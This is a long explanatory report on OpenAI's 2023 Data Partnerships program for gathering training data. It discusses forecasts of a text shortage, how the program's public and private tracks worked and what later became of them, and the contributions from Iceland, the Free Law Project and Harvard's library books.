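# OpenAI Data Partnerships and the search for new training data

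## Why OpenAI wanted data from beyond the public web

OpenAI Data Partnerships is a program that OpenAI announced on 9 November 2023 to obtain large datasets from other organizations for training AI models. Partners could add to a public collection or supply data privately. OpenAI named three existing partners: the government of Iceland, the Icelandic company Miðeind, and the Free Law Project, a non-profit with a large collection of legal documents. OpenAI said it wanted models to understand every subject, industry, culture and language, which required "as broad a training dataset as possible". The announcement did not mention a data shortage, although researchers had been predicting for a year that developers would soon run out of good text. The idea that the program was a response to scarcity is therefore an inference.

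### How a language model learns from text

Developers split a language model's training data, the text it learns from, into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, counts a token as 0.8 of an English word on average, so a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the correct token. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this over trillions of tokens.

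After pretraining, a model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers or the documents of one profession. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank or correct the model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. According to Raschka, the model gains knowledge in pretraining, and the later stages let it use that knowledge.

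Forecasts of a text shortage are about pretraining, because only pretraining uses trillions of tokens of text. A dataset far too small to matter in pretraining can still be valuable for fine-tuning or RLHF.

### Why larger models need more text

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute C is therefore about 6 × N × D. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, found that the best results come at around 20 tokens per parameter, or N = D/20. Substituting that into the first formula gives C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives

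D = √(20C/6)

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the main study of the question, uses this relation to project how much text future models will need. OpenAI and Google did not publish the size of the datasets behind GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but outsiders estimate that training such models took around 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The relation then gives a dataset of √(20 × 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6), or about 13 trillion tokens. For comparison, Meta trained its openly released Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

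Under this rule, the data needed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute requires twice the data and a model twice as large. At 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule gives about 26 trillion tokens. Developers had been multiplying their compute for years, much faster than people produce new text. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues found that language datasets were growing by more than 50% a year, while they expected the supply of good text to grow by 4 to 5% a year, in line with the world economy.

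### The forecast at the launch and the later revision

When OpenAI launched the program, the latest forecast was in the 2022 version of the paper. Villalobos and colleagues separated high-quality text, meaning books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, from everything else that people write online. They estimated the high-quality stock at about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. The largest training datasets then held about 2 trillion words and doubled roughly every 16 months. At that rate, datasets would reach 9 trillion words in just under three years, so the researchers expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

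Thirteen trillion tokens is about 10 trillion words. A model with GPT-4's estimated compute, trained on as much data as the rule called for, would already have needed about as much good text as the 2022 paper estimated to exist. Outsiders had to rely on estimates like this one, although OpenAI's staff knew what GPT-4 had actually used.

The 2024 revision is much less alarming, but it came too late to have influenced the launch. In it, Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, adjusted for quality and for training on the same text more than once. Two findings account for most of the change. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold.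 The same year, Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model can train on the same data several times without much loss, which raised the estimate another two to five times. Applying both factors to the earlier estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens gives between 100 and 250 trillion, close to the new figure.

Villalobos and colleagues now estimated that training datasets were growing 2.4 times a year. They expected models to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The date would come sooner if developers trained smaller models on extra text, which they may prefer when they expect many users, because smaller models cost less to run. Epoch AI expects full use by 2027 if developers raise the ratio of tokens to parameters to five times the optimum, and by 2025 if they raise it to a hundred times. The 70-billion-parameter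 version of Llama 3 was trained at ten times the optimum.

The revision also covers text that is not public, the category relevant to Data Partnerships. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and adding both to the web could bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half, because datasets that grow 2.4 times a year triple in about 15 months. They doubt that developers would gain even that much, because training on private messages would gravely violate their writers' privacy, social media posts are probably lower in quality than web pages, and rival companies each control part of the data.

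### Did scarcity drive the program?

The best evidence that OpenAI wanted data from beyond the public web comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 13 November 2023, four days after Data Partnerships launched, the Financial Times published an interview in which he disclosed that the company was working on GPT-5. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) confirms the interview's date. Altman said the model would need more data, from both public and private sources. A program to collect private datasets fits that plan closely.

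A year later, Seetharaman (2024) reported on OpenAI's project to build GPT-5, code-named Orion, in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. OpenAI began a trial run in mid-2023, and it went slowly. Researchers concluded that they needed more diverse, high-quality data than the public internet could provide. In TechSpot's account of the report, the internet did not have enough to make the new model noticeably smarter than the old one. The researchers reached that view before another attempt in early 2024, so Data Partnerships launched during the period when they were worrying about data. However, neither account ties the program to Orion, and the Journal relied on unnamed people close to the project.

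In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, made the general argument at a research conference that data had stopped growing because "we have but one internet". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024) reproduces the remark. It is good evidence of what a leading researcher believed at the end of 2024, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI's managers intended thirteen months earlier.

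OpenAI said it wanted material "not already easily accessible online". This could mean that it had used up the web, or only that it wanted a broader range of data, since it already had what was online. On the day of the launch, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches partner initiative focused on creating AI training datasets* (2023) suggested another motive, that OpenAI wanted outside help because good datasets take time and money to build. Altman also said in 2024 that OpenAI had enough data for its next model. That counts against an acute shortage, though Altman had strong commercial reasons to sound confident, and "enough" may have included data that OpenAI had by then licensed, commissioned or generated.

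The amount of text available also counts against the simplest version of the scarcity explanation, that OpenAI needed more text than the public web could supply. The largest stores of non-public text are posts and private messages, but OpenAI told prospective partners that it did not want personal information. That ruled out most of the text that could have delayed the point at which training data runs out. Archives, companies and governments hold far less, so they were an odd place to look if OpenAI was short of text in bulk.

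OpenAI's interest in data beyond the public web makes more sense if the company lacked particular kinds of text. Seetharaman's reporting supports this, because OpenAI responded to Orion's troubles partly by having people create new data, which no one would do for volume. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for writing is worthwhile only where the web has too little of something specific. On this reading, seeking breadth and responding to scarcity are nearly the same motive, since a model's coverage is narrow where public text is scarce.

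### The forecast in late 2026

Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of human text to be fully used within a period that began in 2026. Progress has continued, and for a while it came largely from sources other than more human text. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that Altman called it the company's last model of the old type, in which each version was bigger and took in more data. By then OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their training is reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so it needs far less new human text. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models gained 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 a year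 for models without reasoning.

Progress in pretraining has since sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models after pretraining alone. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct next token, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. This means the typical probability given to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

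That curve would be unexpected from a company that had hit a hard limit on data. But it is weak evidence about human prose, because OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase, and code is one of the areas where training on AI-generated data works best. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the test set is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

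An explanation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bears more directly on the forecast. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The remark accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer on how to track progress in pretraining. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a figure from the essay discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

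For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the square-root rule gives about 18 trillion tokens, or about 6% of the estimated stock. At Llama 3's higher ratio of tokens to parameters, the figure would be about 58 trillion, or a fifth of the stock. The rule dates from 2022 and Anthropic may well depart from it, and its largest models may have used more compute. But the 2028 date was based on the assumption that compute and datasets would keep growing at their old pace, and the compute for most Claude models apparently has not, so the date now looks too early, if anything.

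Better algorithms help less when there is little text to learn from. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures showing that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and English for nearly half. The large Chinese platforms WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers. Stan also repeats a warning from Epoch AI that good public text could run out worldwide within six years. This seems to be the 2032 end of the 2024 forecast, not a new estimate. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 in fields including manufacturing, healthcare and agriculture.

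## What the program asked for and how it was meant to work

### The data OpenAI wanted

OpenAI (2023) asked for large datasets that reflect human society and were not easy for the public to find online. The data could be text, images, audio or video, in any language and on any topic. OpenAI was "particularly looking for data that expresses human intention", by which it meant long-form writing or conversations rather than "disconnected snippets".

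OpenAI did not explain this preference, but the way models train suggests a reason. What a model can learn from predicting a token depends on how much relevant text came earlier. If a developer has a million tokens in snippets of 20 tokens each, the model has on average about 10 tokens of earlier text for each prediction. If the million tokens are in ten documents of 100,000 tokens each, it has about 50,000. The number of predictions is almost the same, but with the snippets a model can do about as well as possible by learning grammar and which words tend to go together. In a long engineering report on a collapsed bridge, the cause named in the last chapter follows from measurements in the first. The model can predict that cause reliably only by learning how the two are connected.

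Length alone does not make a text useful for training. A telephone directory is long, but its early pages are almost no help in predicting the numbers on later ones. Even short conversations can be useful, because each reply depends on what the other speaker wants, which a chatbot also has to work out.

A model benefits from long documents only if it can process them. MSPoweruser's report on the program's launch noted that OpenAI had recently announced GPT-4 Turbo, which could handle 128,000 tokens at once, or about 102,000 words. Developers need long documents to train a model to use that much text well. This may be one reason OpenAI wanted them, though it did not connect the two announcements.

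OpenAI gave no minimum size for a "large-scale" dataset. A collection of a billion words would be roughly 0.01% of the estimated 13 trillion tokens used to train a model like GPT-4, so its value would have depended on what it contained.

### From application to training text

Applicants began by filling in a form. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Seeks Open-Source, Private Datasets For Safe, Beneficial AGI* lists the ten kinds of applicant that OpenAI invited: academic, research, religious, government, political, media, for-profit, non-profit, grassroots community and individual. The inclusion of individuals is surprising, since few own a large dataset.

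In the announcement, OpenAI gave no criteria for choosing among applicants and did not mention payment. It offered partners models with more knowledge of their field or country, and a chance to "help steer the future of AI". This seems to have meant only that a partner's material would influence what the models learned, because OpenAI offered partners no say in how it built or used its models. If the material went into a general model, organizations that contributed nothing would get the same improvement.

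A regional newspaper might offer fifty years of back issues as scanned PDFs, along with taped interviews. Scanned pages are images, so software must convert them to text using optical character recognition (OCR). Automatic speech recognition transcribes the tapes. OpenAI offered to do both with its own technology. Engadget's *OpenAI wants to work with organizations to build new AI training datasets* suggested that the recordings would also help OpenAI improve its speech recognition and ChatGPT's new voice feature.

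The text would then need cleaning. OCR software can misread worn type, or read across two columns and splice unrelated stories together. A model trained on the result learns the errors, and the splicing destroys the connected text that OpenAI was looking for. OpenAI offered to work with a partner's staff on transcription errors and stray text that software had inserted. For a small archive, this may have been the best part of the offer, since accurate, searchable text is useful with or without AI. But OpenAI did not say whether the partner would receive the cleaned files or could share them.

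The last step before training was to remove sensitive or personal information and anything that belonged to a third party, neither of which OpenAI wanted. The newspaper would have a lot of both. Its death notices and court reports name private people, and freelance writers and photo agencies may own some of what it printed. The preference for conversations made removal harder, because people tend to reveal personal details when they talk. OpenAI also offered to help with this step, which would presumably have required seeing the material, but it did not say what would happen to the unedited copy. It did not offer partners or outsiders an audit to check that the removal had worked.

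This kind of filtering is imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges in *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that its training data may include personal information, even though the company takes steps to reduce it. That statement covers all of OpenAI's data, most of which did not come through partners.

### The public and private tracks

In the Open-Source Archive, the newspaper's text would have joined a public dataset for training language models. Anyone could have used the dataset, including OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI said it would explore using it to train its own open-source models. OpenAI did not name a licence or rule out using the archive for its proprietary models. The newspaper would have had almost no control after publication, because it could not have recalled other people's copies. But a public dataset is easy to audit, since anyone can search it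 for material that should not be there.

Private Datasets were for organizations that wanted to keep their files confidential. Only OpenAI would train on them, and it could use them for its foundation models (the general models behind products such as ChatGPT) or for fine-tuned and custom models. An organization could also use this track just to find out how useful its data might be. OpenAI promised to apply "the level of sensitivity and access controls that you prefer".

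OpenAI did not say whether partners could choose which models their data would train. A custom model built for a newspaper might serve only that newspaper, while a foundation model trained on its archive would also answer questions for rival papers. OpenAI also did not say how long it could keep a private dataset, whether a partner could withdraw one, or whether it would credit the source. Individual contracts may have covered these points.

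### Why deleting a file does not make a model forget it

Access controls determine who can open a file, but they don't affect a model that has already trained on it. During training, each document slightly changes a huge number of parameters, and millions of other documents change the same ones. No particular set of parameters therefore contains the newspaper's archive, and if OpenAI deleted every copy of the files, the model's behavior would not change.

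OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to data and AI* (May 2024) that, after training, a model "does not retain access to data analyzed in training". It meant this as reassurance that its models do not store other people's work, but it also means that a partner who changes its mind cannot have OpenAI find and remove its documents from the model.

The dependable remedy is to train a new model without the data. OpenAI said in the same statement that it trains each generation from scratch on a new dataset, so a withdrawal could take effect in the next one. After releasing the image generator DALL·E 3, OpenAI let people opt their images out of training. It used a digital fingerprint of each image to remove all copies from the training data for the GPT-4o models, according to the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). It did not describe any change to models that had already learned from those images.

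A new model may still learn indirectly from a dataset that a partner has withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company generated some of that model's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If one of those models had learned from the dataset before it was withdrawn, some of that knowledge could pass to the new model through the generated text. The effect is probably small for any one archive, but the partner would have no way to measure it.

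### What became of the two tracks

By December 2026, OpenAI had updated the announcement with an undated note that the program "is not accepting submissions at the moment". Searches that month found no dataset released under the Open-Source Archive.

At the end of March 2025, Altman said OpenAI would release its first open model since GPT-2 in 2019, but the company would not give access to the data behind it (Fortune, 2025). The model came out on 5 August, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. Under the 2023 plan, by contrast, the archive would have been a public dataset, and OpenAI might then have trained open models on it. The closest thing to that archive was a large dataset of scanned books that Harvard released in June 2025 with support from OpenAI and Microsoft (Fortune, 2025).

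The private track is harder to follow, because OpenAI used the term "data partnerships" for more than the 2023 program. In May 2024, OpenAI named three sources of training data: selected public data, "proprietary data from data partnerships", and feedback from people, including its trainers and some users. It cited partners ranging from the government of Iceland to a large private video library that supplied material for the video generator Sora. Three months later, in the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI said its partnerships gave it paywalled content, archives and metadata, and cited the stock-image company Shutterstock as its example.

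GPT-4o is also poor evidence that the open call produced anything. OpenAI pretrained it on data up to October 2023, the month before the call opened. Partners who answered the call could still have supplied documents from before that cutoff, but all the partner data in the model could equally have come from earlier deals.

OpenAI's descriptions of partner data then became shorter. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* of December 2025, which covers GPT-5.2, listed "information that we partner with third parties to access" and gave no examples. OpenAI repeated the phrase in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July 2026 and in its August update. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, it said only that the model had trained on "diverse datasets".

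OpenAI had not stopped using partner data, however. The public summary for GPT-6 Astra, which the EU's AI Act requires, is dated one day before the system card and confirms that the company obtained private text, images, audio and video from third parties. Open Future had complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with only a very brief description of its data. OpenAI later published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) in July.

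The summaries are much longer than the system cards but add little about partners. For both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that partner data covered "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and named no private dataset. Asked on the form whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to non-public archives, or both. In an outside assessment of the GPT-5.5 summary, AIAL pointed out that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, was the only large public dataset OpenAI had listed. An organization that gave OpenAI data in 2023 could not tell from any of these documents whether a current model had been trained on that data.

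### OpenAI's other sources of data

Data Partnerships was one of several ways OpenAI obtained data, and some of the others were well established when it began. Four months before the launch, OpenAI had agreed to license the Associated Press's archive of news stories (Fortune, *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories*, 2023). The table compares the main alternatives.

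| Source | What OpenAI gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawling | Public pages in very large quantities | OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Common Crawl and on pages its own crawler, GPTBot, collected up to May 2026 |
| Publisher licences | Professionally edited writing, including archives | The Associated Press deal of 13 July 2023, reported by Fortune |
| Users' chats | Real requests and the conversations that follow | In May 2024, OpenAI said that users of ChatGPT Free and Plus could choose whether to contribute |
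| Commissioned experts | New examples of professional work | In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experienced professionals had created data for GPT-5.5 |
| Synthetic data | Examples generated by AI models | In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had used three of its earlier models to generate data for GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's data sources differ in whether owners and users must opt out or agree first. OpenAI collects public web pages unless the site's owner objects, usually through robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should not visit. It can use chats from ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, though it said in 2024 that it did not train on business customers' data. Under Data Partnerships, organizations chose whether to apply, and OpenAI needed the data owner's agreement, as it does with a publisher licence.

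The program was also distinctive because partners approached OpenAI. To negotiate a licence, a company has to know that an archive exists and is worth paying for. An open call can bring in material that OpenAI's staff would never have thought to look for, such as the records of a small religious community. The drawback is that each offer requires separate work, because every partner has its own formats, errors and legal problems, whereas a crawler can collect millions of pages with the same software. Each partner may also supply only a tiny fraction of a model's training data.

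Commissioned and synthetic data may have made that work less worthwhile, because with both OpenAI can specify exactly what it needs and have it made. OpenAI stated in the GPT-6 Astra summary that it uses synthetic data partly for subjects, languages, tasks and formats in which specialized training data is "comparatively scarce". This fits the narrower scarcity explanation, that OpenAI lacked particular kinds of text, and it means that by 2026 OpenAI was filling some of the same gaps with its own models. But a model can only generate useful text about things it has some information on, and it cannot reconstruct an archive it has never seen.

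## What Iceland, the Free Law Project and libraries supplied

When OpenAI launched the program, it gave two examples of partnerships, one in Iceland and one with the Free Law Project, and described each in a sentence. More is known about Iceland's contribution because the Icelanders published their own account of it.

### Why Iceland approached OpenAI

Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, and most of them speak English or another second language. OpenAI's case study *Government of Iceland* describes a fear that Icelandic could be effectively extinct in a few generations if it stopped being the country's default language. Children already spend much of their time in English through games and digital media. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, also lists new interactive technologies as a threat, since they mostly work in English. If a chatbot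 is noticeably better in English, Icelanders have a reason to use English with it.

Iceland's parliament resolved unanimously in 2014 to address the problem, and the government later paid for a language technology program that ran from 2019 to 2023. Almannarómur, a non-profit language technology center, led the work. Universities, companies and public institutions produced text collections, voice recordings, and spelling and grammar checkers. They released the results under open licences so that any company could add Icelandic to its products for free.

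Few companies were likely to do this for so small a market without persuasion. In May 2022 Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, led a delegation to American technology companies, and he and his ministers met Altman. The Government of Iceland announced the outcome in a press release, *Head start for Icelandic*, on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4. Icelandic was the first language other than English to feature in the model's development phase. Miðeind, a language technology company, did the practical work with OpenAI. Iceland had approached OpenAI about 18 months before the open call, so its project shows little about whom the call attracted.

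### Training GPT-4 with human feedback

Miðeind had already tried to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the company's founder, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, said the model still could not write grammatical or correct Icelandic.

For GPT-4 he assembled 40 volunteers to carry out RLHF. A volunteer gave the model a prompt, chose the best of its four answers and edited it into an ideal one. OpenAI used this data to train the model further, and said the method produced results with just 100 examples.

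The comparison between 300,000 examples and 100 is of limited use because Miðeind had changed the model as well as the method. GPT-4 already wrote much better Icelandic than its predecessors. A hundred corrected answers are too few to teach a model a language, but they can get it to make better use of what it learned in pretraining. OpenAI also did not define "results" or publish scores from before and after the volunteers' work.

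OpenAI did publish an example of the errors that remained after one round. Asked in Icelandic whether babies there commonly nap outside in a pram, GPT-4 replied that they do, especially in spring and summer, and advised parents to watch the weather. The answer was sensible, but the grammar was not quite right. GPT-4 wrote "fresh clean wind" as *fersk hrein vindur*, using feminine adjectives with a masculine noun, instead of *ferskur hreinn vindur*. It also left the accent out of *rólegri* ("calmer") and dropped a word from the phrase for "furthermore". OpenAI's corrected version still contains the mistake *nægur klætt* (which OpenAI translated as "enough dressed"), where Icelandic needs an adverb instead of the adjective.

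These contributions did little to relieve a shortage of text. The volunteers used very little data to improve GPT-4's answers in one language.

### The curated datasets

In November 2023, however, OpenAI credited the improvement in GPT-4's Icelandic to "curated datasets" from the government and Miðeind. According to the ministry, by September 2024 Iceland had made more than 4 billion words of Icelandic text available to OpenAI, along with tests for measuring the models' progress, and OpenAI had used the text in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model. This is probably the kind of data OpenAI meant. Forty volunteers could not have ranked or corrected 4 billion words, so this was text for a model to learn to predict.

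The ministry did not list what the 4 billion words contained. A likely source is the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, a large collection of texts in many genres that the ministry presented as a model for other countries. Much of the corpus is open to everyone. *IGC2024-Filtered-1* (Daðason, Steingrímsson and Hafsteinsson, 2026) provides a version of the corpus's openly licensed documents filtered for training language models.

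Iceland's data was therefore an awkward match for a program seeking material that was hard to find online. The Icelanders' main contribution may have been selecting and cleaning the data. According to the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, web text tends to be worse in smaller languages than in major ones, and filtering it well requires knowing the language. OpenAI was unlikely to have many employees who could tell good Icelandic from bad.

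Some of the text in Iceland's open collections is less useful for training because of a compromise with writers. Authors worried that a model would reproduce their books or imitate their style. The Writers' Union of Iceland agreed that manuscripts could go into the collections in fragments of about 500 words, in random order and by default without the author's name. A model training on such a fragment has, on average, about 300 tokens of earlier text for each prediction, compared with more than 60,000 in a complete 100,000-word novel. The fragments resemble the "disconnected snippets" that OpenAI did not want, though the ministry did not say whether OpenAI received any.

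Miðeind also found a problem with how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. A developer fixes the list of possible tokens before training, and these lists have favored English. A common English word is usually one token, while an Icelandic word may be several. In most models the amount of calculation grows with the square of a text's length in tokens, so a passage split into twice as many tokens needs about four times as much. The ministry said that Miðeind's exchanges with OpenAI's developers helped them improve later models, especially GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual list. This claim comes from Iceland's side, in a document that Miðeind helped to write, but if it is true, this improvement may have been the project's most useful result, since it also helped speakers of many other languages.

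### Whether the partnership improved the models' Icelandic

On 14 November 2023, five days after the program's launch, Miðeind announced on its news page, *Fréttir og greinar*, that it had helped make GPT-4 much better at Icelandic. Scores on Miðeind's own tests, published on its *Icelandic LLM leaderboard*, show a large improvement across OpenAI's models.

| Model | Inflecting words | Spotting grammar errors | Common sense | Icelandic culture and history |
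|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.1 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.6 | 60.5 | 85.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 68.0 | 85.4 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.2 | 71.5 | 94.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8 | 72.5 | 91.3 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 52.7 |

The scores are out of 100. In the inflection test, a model has to produce the forms of 300 adjective-noun pairs in all four cases, singular and plural. The grammar and common-sense tests each offer two answers, so guessing would score about 50, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did barely better.

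These gains can't be credited to the partnership, because OpenAI changed many other things between models, including their size, training methods and the rest of their training data. To measure the effect of Iceland's data, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without, and give both the same tests. That would be very expensive at the scale of GPT-4, although a pair of small models would give some indication. OpenAI is not known to have published such a comparison.

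Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did very well, although Anthropic and Google had no part in the GPT-4 project. The two models' scores suggest that a developer could reach this level without a special arrangement with Iceland. They do not show that the open Icelandic text was useless, because both models may have trained on the same text.

Miðeind later used models from OpenAI's competitors. It built its translation system, Erlendur, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had found to be the best Claude model at Icelandic, and then switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a human translator came first for English to Icelandic in an international translation competition, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Erlendur and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The difference between Erlendur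 and GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's models would probably have improved at Icelandic without the partnership. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality closely followed each language's share of the web, but that the disadvantage of smaller languages shrank with successive releases. An easier, though rougher, way to look for an effect of the partnership would be to compare Icelandic with Basque and Albanian, which have slightly larger shares of web pages. If Icelandic had gained on them in OpenAI's models but not in other companies' models, the partnership would be a plausible reason.

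The tests also have flaws. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) checked samples from 12 Icelandic test sets. It found no severely flawed questions in the common-sense test in the table, which was translated by people, but no valid questions in the sample from HellaSwag-IS, which was translated by machine. An Icelandic reading test, supposedly translated by hand, gave the word for the bird as an answer where the country Turkey was meant. The paper did not check the inflection test. The grammar test has only 200 sentences, so a difference of four or five points between two models could easily be chance.

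Models still make mistakes that an educated Icelander would notice. In 2025 Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues wrote that models still produced ungrammatical sentences and made-up words in Icelandic, which is why Miðeind runs Erlendur's translations through separate grammar-correction software. *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson, 2025) also found that leading models had room for improvement on a test written by native speakers. Models struggle with grammar in other languages too. Burkert and colleagues asked models to spot grammar errors in sentences that linguists had written to fool them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36 across the 30 languages.

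### Court records from the Free Law Project

The Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a website with a large collection of American court records. The collection includes judges' opinions, information about the judges, filings from PACER (the federal courts' paid records system), and recordings of lawyers arguing before judges. The recordings amount to more than 2,000 days of continuous audio, according to *Open Legal Data and AI*, a talk by Palin, the organization's head of case law.

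Judicial opinions are close to the kind of writing OpenAI asked for. They are long, connected arguments in which a judge sets out the facts, explains the law and applies it to those facts. American court opinions are also in the public domain, so OpenAI did not need a licence to copy them.

But much of this material was already free online, and OpenAI had asked for data that was not. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab has worked with the Free Law Project to release more than 8 million court cases as a public dataset for machine learning. OpenAI may have wanted the records in bulk and in good order so that it didn't have to collect and clean them itself. Palin said the Free Law Project had used machine learning to improve more than a million opinions from another collection. The project could also have supplied recordings or filings that were harder to get elsewhere.

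OpenAI said only that it would include a "large collection of legal documents" in AI training, and Palin's slide about the partnership repeats the company's text. Neither account includes the size of the contribution, whether OpenAI paid for it or what the company could do with it.

The Free Law Project has since also made its records available to AI systems through retrieval, which looks up documents when a user asks a question and does not change the model's parameters. By December 2026 it had connected CourtListener to ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal. If a lawyer asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit in a certain situation, the assistant searches CourtListener, receives the text of relevant opinions and uses it to write an answer.

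For legal research, retrieval has clear advantages over training alone. A model trained on millions of opinions can produce a convincing citation for a case that never existed. With retrieval, it can check that the case is real and quote the opinion. New rulings are available as soon as they reach the database. The Free Law Project can also remove a record so that later searches will not find it, which a partner cannot do with data already used for training.

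A model can retrieve real cases and still reason badly about them. Free Law Project warns that AI's legal mistakes include fake cases and arguments that "quietly hurt the client", and a lawyer can build a bad argument entirely from real cases. Training on court opinions may still help a model follow legal reasoning, even if the model doesn't reliably remember individual cases.

### Books from Harvard and other libraries

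Libraries have supplied far more text than Iceland has. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the 983,004 public domain volumes, containing 242 billion tokens, that Harvard released in June 2025. Google had scanned the books under an agreement that began in 2006. OpenAI and Microsoft gave their support as unrestricted gifts.

The collection fits OpenAI's 2023 request better than the court records do. The volumes average about 246,000 tokens, so they offer plenty of long, connected writing. The scans had existed for years but were not easy to get in bulk. Even working with Harvard and Google, the researchers had to write their own software to retrieve the files, and the downloads took at least 15 days.

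The books are in more than 250 languages, but they are old. About 60% of the volumes in the full collection from which Harvard drew the dataset date from 1820 to 1920. A model could learn a lot from them about Victorian law or literature but very little about modern medicine. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that some of the books contain racist and colonial attitudes, which developers need to take into account when training on them.

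At launch, Harvard allowed only noncommercial use and asked users for contact details. Under those terms, even a company that had helped pay for the public release could not have used it in a commercial model. The planned Open-Source Archive would have been less restricted.

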